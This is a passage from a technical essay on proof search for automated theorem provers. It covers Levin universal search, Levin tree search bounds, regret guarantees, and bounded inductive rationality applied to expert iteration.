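Universal search, which Leonid Levin described in 1973, does choose what to try, and it has a guarantee. It runs all programs side by side and checks everything they output. A program l bits long gets about 2^−l of the computing time. If some program of that length can produce an acceptable proof in t steps, including the time to check it, universal search finds a proof in roughly 2^l × t steps.

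The method is therefore as fast as the best program for the job, apart from a factor that depends only on the program's length. But that factor is about a million for a 20-bit program and 10^30 for a 100-bit one. Universal search in this form also learns nothing, so the same factor applies again to the next statement.

A trained policy can reduce the factor. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018) presents Levin tree search, which uses a policy's probabilities where universal search uses program lengths. It always expands the node with the lowest value of

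d / π,

where d is the node's depth and π is the product of the probabilities of the steps that lead to it. GPT-f's first search rule used the product alone.

If a finished proof has a value of c, the search expands at most c nodes before reaching it. Until then, it expands only nodes with values of at most c, and these form a tree. A node's depth d is the number of nodes on the path to it, including the starting point. At the end of each branch, the probability π is therefore at least d/c. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so the depths of the branch ends add up to at most c. Every node in the tree lies on the path to some branch end, so the tree has at most c nodes.

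For a proof ten steps below the starting point, d is 11. If the policy gives each step a probability of 0.5, the search expands at most 11,264 nodes. If training raises each probability to 0.8, the limit falls to 102. The limit holds for any policy, including a neural network, as long as each node represents everything that remains to be proved.

The bound shows how much a better policy helps, but not whether training will produce one. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) addresses training by using a simpler kind of policy, for which the loss function is convex. A convex function has no low points other than its lowest, so small downhill steps lead towards the best setting. Convexity can be used to prove a regret guarantee, which limits how much worse the learner does in total than the best fixed setting chosen in hindsight. The paper notes that convexity is "almost certainly lost"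 for neural networks.

Another limitation of the regret guarantee is that it compares the learner only with competitors that train on the same solutions, whereas a prover in expert iteration finds its own. Suppose one prover finds a clumsy 60-step proof of a statement, and another finds a proof in five steps. The first may learn as well as possible from its own proof and still take much longer to find proofs of similar statements. The paper leaves open whether a learner can have a guarantee against competitors that start from the same problems and find their own solutions. Expert iteration would need such a guarantee, and it would have to hold for neural networks.

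### Agents that test hypotheses by acting

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) defines rational decision-making for agents that, like logical inductors, don't know every logical consequence of what they know. Instead of traders, it uses hypotheses that recommend actions and promise rewards. Roughly, a rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that keep their promises of high rewards.

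To apply this to a prover, we can treat each proof attempt as an action, with a reward of 1 if the checker accepts the proof. One hypothesis might recommend clearing the denominators in every inequality with fractions, and promise success in 60% of attempts. Another might recommend a substitution and promise 40%. If tests show that clearing denominators works 20% of the time and the substitution 40%, the agent should use the substitution. It must still test clearing denominators occasionally, because it might work better on later statements. Tests in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would continue forever but take up only 20 of the first million rounds.

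Testing is necessary because a prover that never tries a method gets no evidence that the method would have worked. In a logical inductor's market, the deductive process settles every bet on a theorem, whether or not anyone acted on it. This theory therefore models a prover's search better than logical induction does, and it includes the choice of what to try, which an inductor lacks.

Expert iteration doesn't clearly meet the theory's standard, though. A policy usually gives every possible step some probability, but training can reduce that probability too quickly. If the chance of trying a method in round t is 1/t, the expected number of tries passes 14 in the first million rounds and grows without limit, but if the chance is 1/t², the expected number never reaches 2. The rank bias that He and colleagues found in GRPO makes this problem worse, because it makes common proofs more likely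 and neglects rare ones. Adding occasional tests of neglected methods would help, but a real prover could test only a tiny part of an infinite list, and even a guarantee that every method is eventually tested wouldn't limit how long each one waits.

The choice of reward also matters, because an agent rewarded for each accepted proof, and free to choose its statements, would do best by proving easy theorems over and over. AlphaProof's matchmaker avoids this by giving little weight to statements the system has already proved. In the theory, the reward would have to favor new or useful theorems.

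Rewards for proofs also give the agent no reason to form beliefs about theorems it cannot prove. No attempt to prove S(5) or its negation earns a reward. An agent that expects no reward from either is completely rational under this theory, and it has no opinion about which is true. Rewarding it for correct bets would help only if the bets were eventually settled, and in practice no proof of S(5) will ever arrive. Logical induction remains the better model for beliefs formed before a proof is available.
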